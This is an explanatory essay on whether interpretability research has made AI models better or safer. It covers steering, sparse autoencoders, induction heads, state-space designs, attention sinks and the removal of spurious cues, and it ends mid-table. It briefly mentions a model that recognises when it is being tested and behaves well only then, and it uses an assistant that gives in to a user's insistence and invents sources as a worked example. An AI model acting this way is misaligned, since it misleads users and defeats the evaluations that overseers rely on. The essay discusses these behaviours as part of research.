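# Has interpretability research produced better or safer AI models? The record so far

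## What counts as an improvement owed to interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Developers choose the training data and procedure, but training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can therefore know exactly how a network was trained and still not know why it gives a particular answer.

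Researchers have looked inside neural networks since the 1980s. Between 2016 and 2019 they compiled a large catalogue of the information that the inner layers of language models carry, and by 2024 they could automatically extract millions of candidate concepts from a large model (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers intervene on a network's internals to find out what causes its behaviour. Many of them hope this will lead to better or safer models, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call largely untested. Testing it requires some agreement on what counts as an improvement and when interpretability should get credit for it.

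### The basic vocabulary

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while it processes an input. Language models compute one at every layer for every word or piece of a word. The numbers depend on context, so the activation at "bank" differs between "river bank" and "savings bank".

Single numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret, because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that represent a recognisable concept. A feature for the colour blue would be strong when the text is about blue and weak otherwise, and raising it would make the model more likely to mention blue things.

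A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property. For instance, a probe trained on examples of harmful and harmless requests can estimate the probability that a new request is harmful. Probes detect only correlation, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output.

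A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and its training minimises this quantity, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original activation, z is the list of feature strengths that the SAE computes from it, and ĥ is the activation that the SAE rebuilds from z. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this term. Counting the active features would match the aim more directly, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "Python code that reads and writes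 files". The rebuilt activation loses some information. When researchers put an SAE with 16 million features inside OpenAI's GPT-4, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

*Ablation* means removing a feature or component, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what changes or to block its effect. If a model no longer completes "the sky is" with "blue" after a researcher ablates the blue feature, that feature contributed to the original completion.

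*Steering* changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a vector to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v gives the direction of the change and α its strength. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a medical assistant that gives in too easily. A user reports having fainted, and the model advises going to a hospital. When the user insists that it was only stress, the model agrees. To correct this, a developer runs the model on pairs of texts, one in which the assistant stands by its advice and one in which it gives in, and takes the average difference between their activations as v. Adding αv to the activations at each step of an answer makes the model more likely to stand by its advice, without changing its weights.

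### Actionable findings

A correct finding about a network's internals may have no practical effect. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning that it yields insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action here is a human decision that nobody would have taken without the insight. A study that explains why an existing technique works does not meet this condition unless somebody then does something different as a result.

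Orgad and colleagues measure actionability along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, ranging from a remark that a result "could inform safety research" to a full specification with implementation details. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action helps, ranging from an untested idea to systematic measurement of outcomes that matter outside the field.

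Their example of work that scores low on both dimensions is a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, who described certain layers of language models as a memory in which an input pattern calls up stored content, but recommended no particular action. A 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues scores high on both. They gave an exact recipe for model editing, which means changing selected weights to alter a stored fact without retraining the whole model, and measured the results. Their method drew on the memory account, so a finding that scores low at publication can still prove useful. Work can also score high on one dimension and low on the other, as with precise proposals for training or running models more efficiently that nobody has tried yet.

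Hullman objects in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that these criteria still leave too much unspecified. For example, detecting whether a model was trained on toxic text could mean many different tasks, depending on what the auditor can see, how answers are scored and how common such training is. Hullman wants researchers to specify these details in advance and then calculate two reference points: the best score possible from the base rates alone, and the best score possible with perfect use of the available information. If the first is 80% and the second 83%, no explanation method could show a gain of more than three points, and a disappointing result would reflect the task more than the method. The objection refines the proposal by Orgad and colleagues more than it contradicts it, and it applies most strongly to studies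 in which people use explanations to make decisions.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to any claimed success. Did the interpretability finding cause the change? Did the change beat a baseline, meaning a simpler method such as rewording the prompt or ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples)? Did the model keep its other abilities? And did anyone adopt the change in a model that people use?

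Crediting an improvement to interpretability requires two causal claims. The first is that the internal component causes the behaviour, which researchers can check by ablating it and comparing the result with the ablation of random components of the same size. The second is that the finding led to the developers' decision, a historical question that no experiment on the network can settle. Developers sometimes try a fix on a hunch and find the internal explanation later. Even a correct causal account does not guarantee control, because networks often compute the same thing along several routes, and blocking one may leave the others open. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also requires claims about internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

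The field has been lax about baselines. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers are "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Atticus Geiger, who works on such methods, conceded in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* that researchers are often not eager to run the strongest baselines for controlling a model, such as fine-tuning. Sharkey and colleagues consider the highest test of an interpretability tool to be a fair comparison with rival methods on real tasks that the researchers have not chosen to favor their tool.

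Audits, like repairs, need a baseline. If an auditor has a tool that reads a model's internals but can also question the model, the questions alone could explain the audit's success. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and proves a limit on what a tool can add. If the best possible predictor of a model's answers already has a record of past answers and the model's own explanation of them, a tool can raise its accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool's output provides about the next answer beyond that record and explanation. If I is zero, the tool cannot improve the prediction, even if it describes the internals accurately.

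Side effects also need to be measured. Barez and colleagues define the specificity of an intervention as its effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. A fix that changes a fault rate by 8 points and a control arithmetic score by 2 points has a specificity of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. This measure depends on the choice of controls, because it misses damage to abilities that nobody tested.

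Adoption is the hardest of the four to interpret. A good method may go unused for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. Orgad and colleagues point out that using these methods takes specialised knowledge, and that most need access to weights that companies keep private. A company may also adopt a method because it is cheap, without having shown that it beats the alternatives. Use in the field does test how a method handles distribution shift, the difference between the data it was built on and the data it is later used on, which laboratory work often misses. Steering vectors often weaken on tasks that differ slightly from the original one, and, as Barez and colleagues note, a vector that has stopped working raises no error.

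### An invented example

Suppose an assistant invents a source in 20% of the answers that need one. Researchers find a feature that activates strongly just before the assistant invents a source, and they ablate it. A colleague who doesn't know about the feature instead adds a sentence to the assistant's instructions, telling it to admit when it has no source. The team tests each version on 1,000 questions.

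| Version of the assistant | Faulty answers in 1,000 | Fault rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 200 | 20% |
| Random feature ablated | 200 | 20% |
| Suspect feature ablated | 120 | 12% |
| New instruction, no ablation | 110 | 11% |

The drop from 200 to 120 is about five times the standard error for samples of this size, and ablating a random feature has no effect, so the suspect feature does contribute to the fault. The gap between 120 and 110 is smaller than the standard error, so the two fixes work about equally well. The finding was correct, but the method added nothing because one sentence of English did the same job. A paper that reported the fall from 20% to 12% without this comparison would be accurate but misleading.

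Slightly different details would change the verdict. If both fixes together brought the rate down to 5%, they would be correcting different faults, and the ablation would lower the rate by six points beyond what the instruction achieved alone. The ablation might also be the better choice, even at 12%, if the instruction made the assistant withhold sources it knew. And if the colleague wrote the instruction because the feature had showed what triggers the fault, interpretability would deserve some credit for the 11% as well, even though the change made to the product was a prompt.

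### Better models, safer models and safer systems

"Improvement" can mean three things that are easy to confuse. A better model does its task more accurately or at lower cost. A safer model is less prone to cause harm, no matter who runs it. A safer system adds checks around an unchanged model.

Developers can stop a model from giving a user bomb-making instructions by changing its weights so that it no longer supplies them, or by leaving the model alone and running a probe on its activations that halts the answer. The user gets no instructions either way, and the difference shows only if the probe fails or someone removes it. Barez and colleagues make this point about filters on inputs and outputs, which leave the model's own behaviour unchanged, so anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the filter. The same is true of a probe that only reads activations. The distinction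 matters less for a model that a company runs on its own servers, since users never have access to the weights, and a monitor there may prevent real harm. Steering falls in between, because it leaves the weights unchanged but alters what the network computes for as long as the operator keeps adding the vector.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim to improve models' performance as well as their safety. Orgad and colleagues count both as improvements. Some researchers they cite think safety is the only proper goal, and treat performance gains as a dual-use problem, because knowledge that helps make models safe also helps make them more powerful.

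### The dispute

Sceptics hold that interpretability has rarely changed how anyone builds or runs a model, and that where it has, simpler methods usually work as well. Defenders answer that the field is young, and that tests of behaviour alone can miss a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Defenders disagree about what to do next. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress with proxy tasks, and called on others to do the same. That month, David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, published a defence of curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful.

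## Case histories: network designs changed after looking inside

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls it unfair to say that interpretability has brought no improvements, and lists counterexamples: an image classifier from 2013, language models that drew on the discovery of "induction heads", and image models with "register tokens". Potts also says that studying attention, the operation that moves information between the words of a text, led to several fundamental improvements. All these examples concern a network's architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that developers fix before training. They improved accuracy, speed and memory use, but Potts concedes that interpretability has had no comparable success in safety yet.

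### An image classifier with finer filters

In 2012 a convolutional network by Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how strongly each patch matches the filter. The distance a filter moves between patches is its stride.

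Zeiler and Fergus complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that nobody knew why these networks worked so well, so the only way to improve them was trial and error. They built a tool that takes one activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse, back to pixels. This produces a picture of the pattern that caused the activation.

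The tool exposed two faults in the 2012 design. The first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second layer contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart. Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4 pixels. They cut the stride to 2 and shrank the filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7.

| Network | Wrong on first guess | Right answer not in top five |
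| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of the 2012 design | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their revised design | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Revised design with wider middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The new pictures showed no aliasing, and the error fell by 2.1 points on the first measure and 1.6 on the second. But Zeiler and Fergus had also restored connections in layers 3 to 5 that the 2012 team left out when splitting their network across two processors. They did not report results for the first-layer change alone, so its share of the gain is unknown. For comparison, widening the middle layers, which needed no pictures, cut the error by another 0.9 points (last row of the table).

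The finer stride also increased computation. Halving the stride quadruples the number of patches, while a 7×7 filter needs 49/121 as many multiplications per patch as an 11×11 filter, so the first layer needs about 1.6 times as many in total. Even so, ResNet, a 2015 design that became a standard image classifier, also starts with 7×7 filters at stride 2.

### How an induction head works

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers move information between them. Each attention layer contains several heads. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and collects information from those tokens in proportion to the weights.

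In 2021, researchers at Anthropic found pairs of attention heads that together copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. For example, if a story introduces "Marta Quill" and later reaches "Marta" again, the heads copy "Quill" as a prediction for the next token, assuming each name is one token.

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the next position. The activation at "Quill" now also records that "Marta" came just before.
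2. In a later layer, at the second "Marta", the *induction head* gives its highest score to positions that record a preceding "Marta". That leads it to "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" forward, which raises the probability that the model outputs "Quill" next.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including a name that never occurred in training. The induction head needs the previous-token head, because without it nothing at "Quill" would match "Marta".

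*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, measured as how much a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the improvement came earlier or later too.

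In small models made only of attention layers, ablating induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is strong causal evidence. For large models, Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was mainly correlational. Barez and colleagues also note that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and other kinds of components. Anyone who designs a new architecture around induction heads is therefore betting that a finding from small models also matters in large ones.

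### H3

Attention is expensive, since its computing cost grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models are a cheaper alternative. They read a text in order and keep a memory of fixed size, which they update at each token:

s_t = A s_{t−1} + B x_t,  y_t = C s_t

Here x_t is the current input, s_t is the memory and y_t is the output. The model learns A, B and C during training, and in the early versions they stay the same for every token. These models did well on audio but did worse than transformers on language.

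Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two toy tasks, crediting Olsson and colleagues with the argument that these tasks matter. In the induction-head task, a model must output the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it receives pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" appears again. A two-layer transformer solved both tasks. Two existing state-space models did worse: S4D scored 35.6% on induction and 86.0% on recall, and Gated State Spaces scored 6.8% and 78.0%. Guessing would give 5% and 25%.

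Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the sequence. Their new layer, H3, supplies both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them number by number. SSM_shift is a state-space model whose memory shifts one place at each token, from [a, b, c] to [0, a, b], so recent tokens stay available. Multiplying its output by V lets a value through only if the right key came just before. SSM_diag holds that value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by Q outputs it when the key appears again. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

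The resemblance to the induction circuit is deliberate. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues work out how two attention layers solve associative recall. The first layer places each token's predecessor beside it, using weights that approximate the same shift as H3's, and the second looks for a match. They also describe H3 as "loosely inspired" by linear attention, a 2020 approximation of attention that needs less computation, and they took H3's multiplications from it. Interpretability research therefore supplied the diagnosis and part of the design. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap between state-space layers and attention in language modelling, and highlights how concrete the diagnosis was.

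Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million weights on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, a score for prediction error where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Type of layer | No attention layers | Two attention layers kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
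| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. H3 alone came close to that score and beat the older design by 3 points. The hybrid of H3 and two attention layers did better than the transformer, but the older design did almost as well with the same two layers, so the new layer accounts for only 0.2 points of the hybrid's gain. Pure H3 also did poorly on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, where it averaged 40.4% without worked examples, compared with 53.9% for the hybrid and about 50% for comparable transformers.

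### Based and Mamba

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that H3 and similar designs still trailed attention on real text, even though they had solved associative recall on toy tasks. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier pair, although these made up only 6.4% of the text. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million weights did better than a rival with 1.4 billion. The toy tasks had been too easy because they required only one recall per text, at a fixed position and from a tiny vocabulary, while real text requires many recalls, at varying distances and from a large vocabulary.

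Arora and colleagues made this discovery by sorting the models' errors by type of token, which did not require examining activations. Associative recall did not originate in interpretability research either. Arora and colleagues trace it to memory models from 1969 and 1982, and say that work on induction heads gave designers a reason to use it as a test.

Much the same group then built Based, whose design follows from a trade-off between memory and recall (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*). Within each type of network, a larger memory almost always meant better recall, and the researchers proved that a model's running memory must grow with the number of items it has to recall. Based combines exact attention over the last 64 tokens or fewer, for precise comparisons, with linear attention over the whole text,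 to cover long distances.

At 1.3 billion weights, Based beat Mamba, the strongest comparable design, by an average of 6.2 points on three tests that depend on recall. It was still about 22 points behind a transformer on the same tests, so it closed less than a quarter of the gap between Mamba and the transformer. But it generated text up to 24 times as fast as a transformer with an optimised form of attention. Arora and colleagues cite the induction-head paper for attention's strength at recall and as one source of the recall task, but they do not derive their layer from the induction-head circuit. Potts's claim that induction heads "led to" Based is therefore true only indirectly.

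The claim about Mamba is stronger. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced its "selective state updates". Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, do say that they built on intuition from two toy tasks, of which one is the induction-head task. The other is selective copying, in which a model must remember certain tokens and ignore filler between them. Older state-space models fail at it because A, B and C do not depend on the input, so they treat filler and content alike. Mamba computes B, C and the size of each update from the current token. In the simplest case its memory follows this rule:

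s_t = (1 − g_t) s_{t−1} + g_t x_t

The gate g_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on x_t. When it is near 0, the token leaves the memory unchanged, and when it is near 1, the token replaces what was there. Gu and Dao point out that this is the classical gate of recurrent neural networks, and they chose the exact form of the update because of that connection. Earlier researchers had also tried letting the update vary, but slow training held them back, because the fast way to train state-space models requires fixed parameters. Much of the Mamba paper describes a new algorithm that gets around this limitation on graphics processors.

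The change worked very well on the toy tasks. Replacing fixed parameters with input-dependent ones raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0% in an otherwise unchanged network. On the induction-head task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and made no errors on sequences of more than a million, while no other method worked beyond twice its training length. On real text, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights averaged 63.3% on common-sense and language tests, compared with 59.1% for Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, and 61.7% for a Pythia more than twice as large.

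Induction heads are therefore documented as one of the two tasks that motivated Mamba and as a test of the result. The phrase "directly influencing" is defensible in that sense, but it overstates the connection if it suggests that the circuit determined the update rule, which has an older source.

### Register tokens

Vision transformers cut images into square patches and apply attention to them, treating them like tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2023) noticed odd bright spots in the attention maps of large models. About 2% of patches had activations roughly ten times as large as the rest. These patches were mostly in uniform background such as sky, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours contain.

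Probes trained on the activations at these patches recovered a patch's position and pixels poorly, but they identified the whole image unusually well. On a set of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 79% from a single bright patch and 17% from an ordinary one. This suggests that the network had learned to overwrite uninformative patches and use them to store information about the whole image. Doing so does little harm when the task is to label the whole image, but it degrades performance on tasks that depend on where things are in the image.

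Darcet and colleagues gave the network somewhere else to put this information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which correspond to no part of the image and which the network discards at the end. Retraining with registers removed the bright patches. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, improved from 35% to 55% on a standard test of locating objects without labels, while its ImageNet accuracy barely moved (84.3% to 84.8%). But a second model, OpenCLIP, got slightly worse at locating objects.

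In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang and colleagues strengthened the causal account by identifying a small set of neurons that produce the large activations. They redirected those neurons' output to an extra, untrained token while the model ran, which gave much of the benefit of registers without retraining. A designer could have added spare tokens on a hunch, but would probably not have found those neurons by adjusting settings and watching the accuracy. Meta kept registers in DINOv3, released in 2025.

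### Attention sinks

Language models have a similar habit, and here simple arithmetic explains it. An attention head turns its scores r into weights with the softmax function:

w_i = e^{r_i} / Σ_j e^{r_j}

An attention head's weights must sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. An induction head, for instance, has nothing to copy if the current token has not occurred before. If there are five irrelevant tokens, each with a score of 0, each gets a weight of 20%, and the head passes on an average of irrelevant information. If the first token instead scores 6, its weight is e⁶/(e⁶ + 4) = 403.4/407.4, or 99%. As long as that token contributes almost nothing to the output, the head has almost no effect. If a relevant token with a score of 10 appears later, it gets 98% of the weight, so the head can still pass on relevant information.

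The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. Xiao and colleagues (2023) named such tokens *attention sinks* in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Engineers wanted to run chatbots indefinitely by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, but the output collapsed as soon as the first token dropped out. The table continues the example and shows why.

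| Situation | Weight on the first token | Weight on each other token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five scores are 0 | 20% | 20% |
| The first token scores 6, the others 0 | 99% | 0.25% |
| The first token has left the memory | – | 25% |
| All scores are 0, plus a learned sink of 6 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

Once the sink is gone, four irrelevant tokens that together had 1% of the attention weight have all of it. Xiao and colleagues fixed this by permanently keeping the first four tokens in memory along with the recent ones. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, perplexity on long books was 5,158 without the first tokens and 5.40 with them. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which shows that their position mattered much more than their content. The method kept models stable over four million tokens of text, although they could not recall anything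 that had left the memory.

This fix left trained models alone, but the explanation also suggested a change to the design. If heads need a place to put unused weight, developers can provide one. Xiao and colleagues trained small models with a dedicated sink token and found that one was enough. A still simpler version adds a learned number b to the softmax:

w_i = e^{r_i} / (e^b + Σ_j e^{r_j})

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. In the last row of the table, b is 6, so five irrelevant tokens together receive 1.2% of the weight and the rest is not assigned to any token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, have a learned term of this kind in every attention head, and OpenAI refers to attention sinks in its description of the models.

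### Outlier activations and low-precision inference

Sinks are connected to a problem that engineers had already met when storing numbers in fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory a model needs, but 8 bits allow only about 255 levels, and the largest number determines their spacing. If the largest activation is 2, the levels are 0.016 apart and 0.2 is stored with little error, but if it is 60, they are 0.47 apart and 0.2 is rounded to zero.

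Dettmers and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that transformers above roughly 6.7 billion weights have such outliers in every layer, always in the same few positions of the activation. Setting these positions, about 0.1% of the total, to zero made perplexity 600 to 1,000% worse. Setting an equal number of random positions to zero changed it by about 0.1%. A causal claim requires this kind of comparison with random components. The result also showed that the outliers could not simply be deleted. The researchers instead computed the outliers in 16 bits and everything else in 8, which let them run models with up to 175 billion weights with almost no loss of accuracy. Their software became a common way to fit large models onto small machines.

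A year later, *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko et al., 2023) traced the outliers to attention heads that had learned to do almost nothing. These heads put nearly all their attention weight on one unimportant token. That requires a large difference in attention scores, which the network creates by producing extreme activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) confirmed the link to attention sinks in newer models, where a handful of activations, often at the first token, can be many thousands of times larger than the typical one.

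Bondarenko and colleagues then tried two designs that make it easy for an attention head to do nothing. One lets softmax weights reach exactly zero, and the other multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. Converting an ordinary version of BERT, an early language model, to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 4.5 to over 1,000. With either change, perplexity stayed below 5 after conversion.

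Gated attention reached large models two years later. Qiu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that adding a gate to each head's output cut the average attention weight on the first token from 47% to 5%, made training more stable and slightly improved accuracy. Alibaba, whose Qwen team did this work, used the gate in Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026).

Designs that grew out of the recall research are also in use. IBM's Granite 4.0 (2025) has nine layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, for every attention layer, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family also mixes the two. Keeping a few attention layers is consistent with the H3 experiment's finding that a small amount of attention helps a lot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the architecture of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell how much those models use the same ideas.

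### Was this interpretability?

A sceptic can accept every number above and still object that this was ordinary engineering. Xiao and colleagues had a chatbot that broke, and Dettmers and colleagues had a compression method that failed on large models. Both groups looked at the numbers and found the odd ones, as engineers do, and neither needed a sparse autoencoder or a circuit diagram.

Potts acknowledges that the analyses behind major innovations may be informal and rely on intuition, "but it is still interpretability work". Orgad and colleagues also define interpretability broadly, to include any work that aims to explain or analyse a model. By that standard, Potts is right about registers, sinks and outliers. In each case researchers examined activations or attention weights, formed an explanation of what the network was doing, and derived a fix from it. The findings are therefore actionable,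 whatever the researchers called their work.

If looking at activations during debugging counts as interpretability, then interpretability has certainly improved models, but the definition covers nearly everyone who has debugged one. The successes therefore provide little evidence about whether the field's specialised methods are worth the effort, which is what most sceptics doubt. Of the cases here, only induction heads came out of the research programme of mechanistic interpretability, and their contribution to later designs was a diagnosis and a test. Zeiler and Fergus also built a dedicated tool. The other cases relied on plots, simple probes and ablations. Based is borderline even under Potts's definition, since its main evidence came from the models' errors.

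The other objection is that trial and error would have found the same designs, and sometimes it did. *Primer* (2021) describes an automated search over variations of the transformer. One of the two most reliable improvements it found was a short convolution on the inputs to attention, which mixes each token with the few before it. This is much of what a previous-token head and the shift in H3 do, and the search found it before anyone had published an account of induction heads. With all its changes, the new design matched a transformer's quality using less than half the computing power. Gated attention has a similar history. Qiu and colleagues compared some 30 variants at large scale and then explained why the best one worked. Recurrent networks had also used gates for decades before Mamba.

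A search finds only what its designers allow it to vary and what its score rewards. Registers hardly changed ImageNet accuracy, so a search that scored designs on ImageNet would probably have missed them. Keeping four old tokens in a chatbot's memory is a trivial change, but it looks pointless until someone knows what those tokens do. Here the explanation seems to have saved real effort. The case is weaker for the 2013 classifier, because filter size and stride are numbers that anyone might have tried varying.

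Orgad and colleagues describe current architecture design as largely trial and error. They argue that knowing how a network works could narrow the options and reduce the labour and computing power needed to search them. None of the papers behind these cases measured this saving. Doing so would require comparing two teams with the same budget, one given a diagnosis of the network's inner workings and the other relying on search alone.

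Potts also addresses the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat systems that experts fill with human knowledge. Elaborate hand-crafted designs should therefore lose out in time, but Potts argues that interpretability need not lead to them. One example is positional encodings, which give a transformer information about word order. Researchers studied why the early versions failed on long texts and found replacements that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Registers, learned sinks and gates also support Potts's argument, because they contain no expert knowledge about language or images and add only a few tokens or a small set of weights to a network that developers can keep scaling up.

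## Experiments on removing spurious cues

Interpretability might help to repair a trained model that relies on a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, one network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Such a network may fail at a new hospital.

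### How a model learns a spurious cue

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error, so the network can learn any pattern that helps. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong background, so a program that used only the background would get 95% of them right. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that networks also tend to learn simple patterns, such as background texture, over complex ones, such as the shape of a bird.

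Overall test accuracy hides the problem because test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same cue. Researchers therefore divide the test set into groups, here the four combinations of bird type and background, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), an ordinary network averaged 98.1% accuracy on Waterbirds, with the groups weighted as in the training data, but 74.9% on its worst group.

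### The horse classifier

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The paper compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises local image patterns, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

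To see what each program relied on, the researchers took its score for "horse" and passed it backwards through the computation, dividing it at each step among the inputs that had contributed to it. Every pixel ends up with a share R_p of the score f(x), and the shares add up to the whole:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Heatmaps of each pixel's share of the prediction showed that the network relied mostly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied on a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which the benchmark's creators had missed.

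Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a sports car in a meadow, it labelled the image "horse". By contrast, removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. These edits are the causal evidence, and they don't require looking inside the program. The heatmap was useful for choosing which part of the image to edit.

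Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also grouped them automatically by similarity. The groups showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue borders that appeared when software padded the pictures to a square. The researchers had missed this cue when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories.

Lapuschkin and colleagues diagnosed the horse classifier but did not repair it. Several of them worked on repairs in a follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019). Deleting the affected pictures and retraining throws away good pictures of horses, so Anders and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One method finds the direction in the activations that represents the unwanted cue and suppresses it. The other continues training with the cue added to images of every category, so that it no longer predicts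 any of them. They reported that both methods reduced reliance on cues in tests on coloured digits, ImageNet, faces and skin lesions.

### SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to make a similar repair in a language model. Its method, SHIFT, is meant for cases where the training data contain no examples that separate the cue from the task. The paper tested SHIFT on short biographies, where the task was to predict the person's profession and the spurious cue was gender.

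1. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession coincided perfectly in these data.
2. They estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set each SAE feature to zero. The features with the largest effects, 67 in all, formed the "circuit" behind its answers.
3. They read the texts on which each of these features was strongest and judged whether it had anything to do with profession. One responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN". They judged 55 features irrelevant, including the first of these, and kept the second.
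4. They ablated the 55 features.
5. They retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies. The bias did not return, because the features that carried most of the information about gender were no longer available.

The result was then tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table's middle column, 50% means the answers carry no information about gender.

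| Method | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier restricted to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
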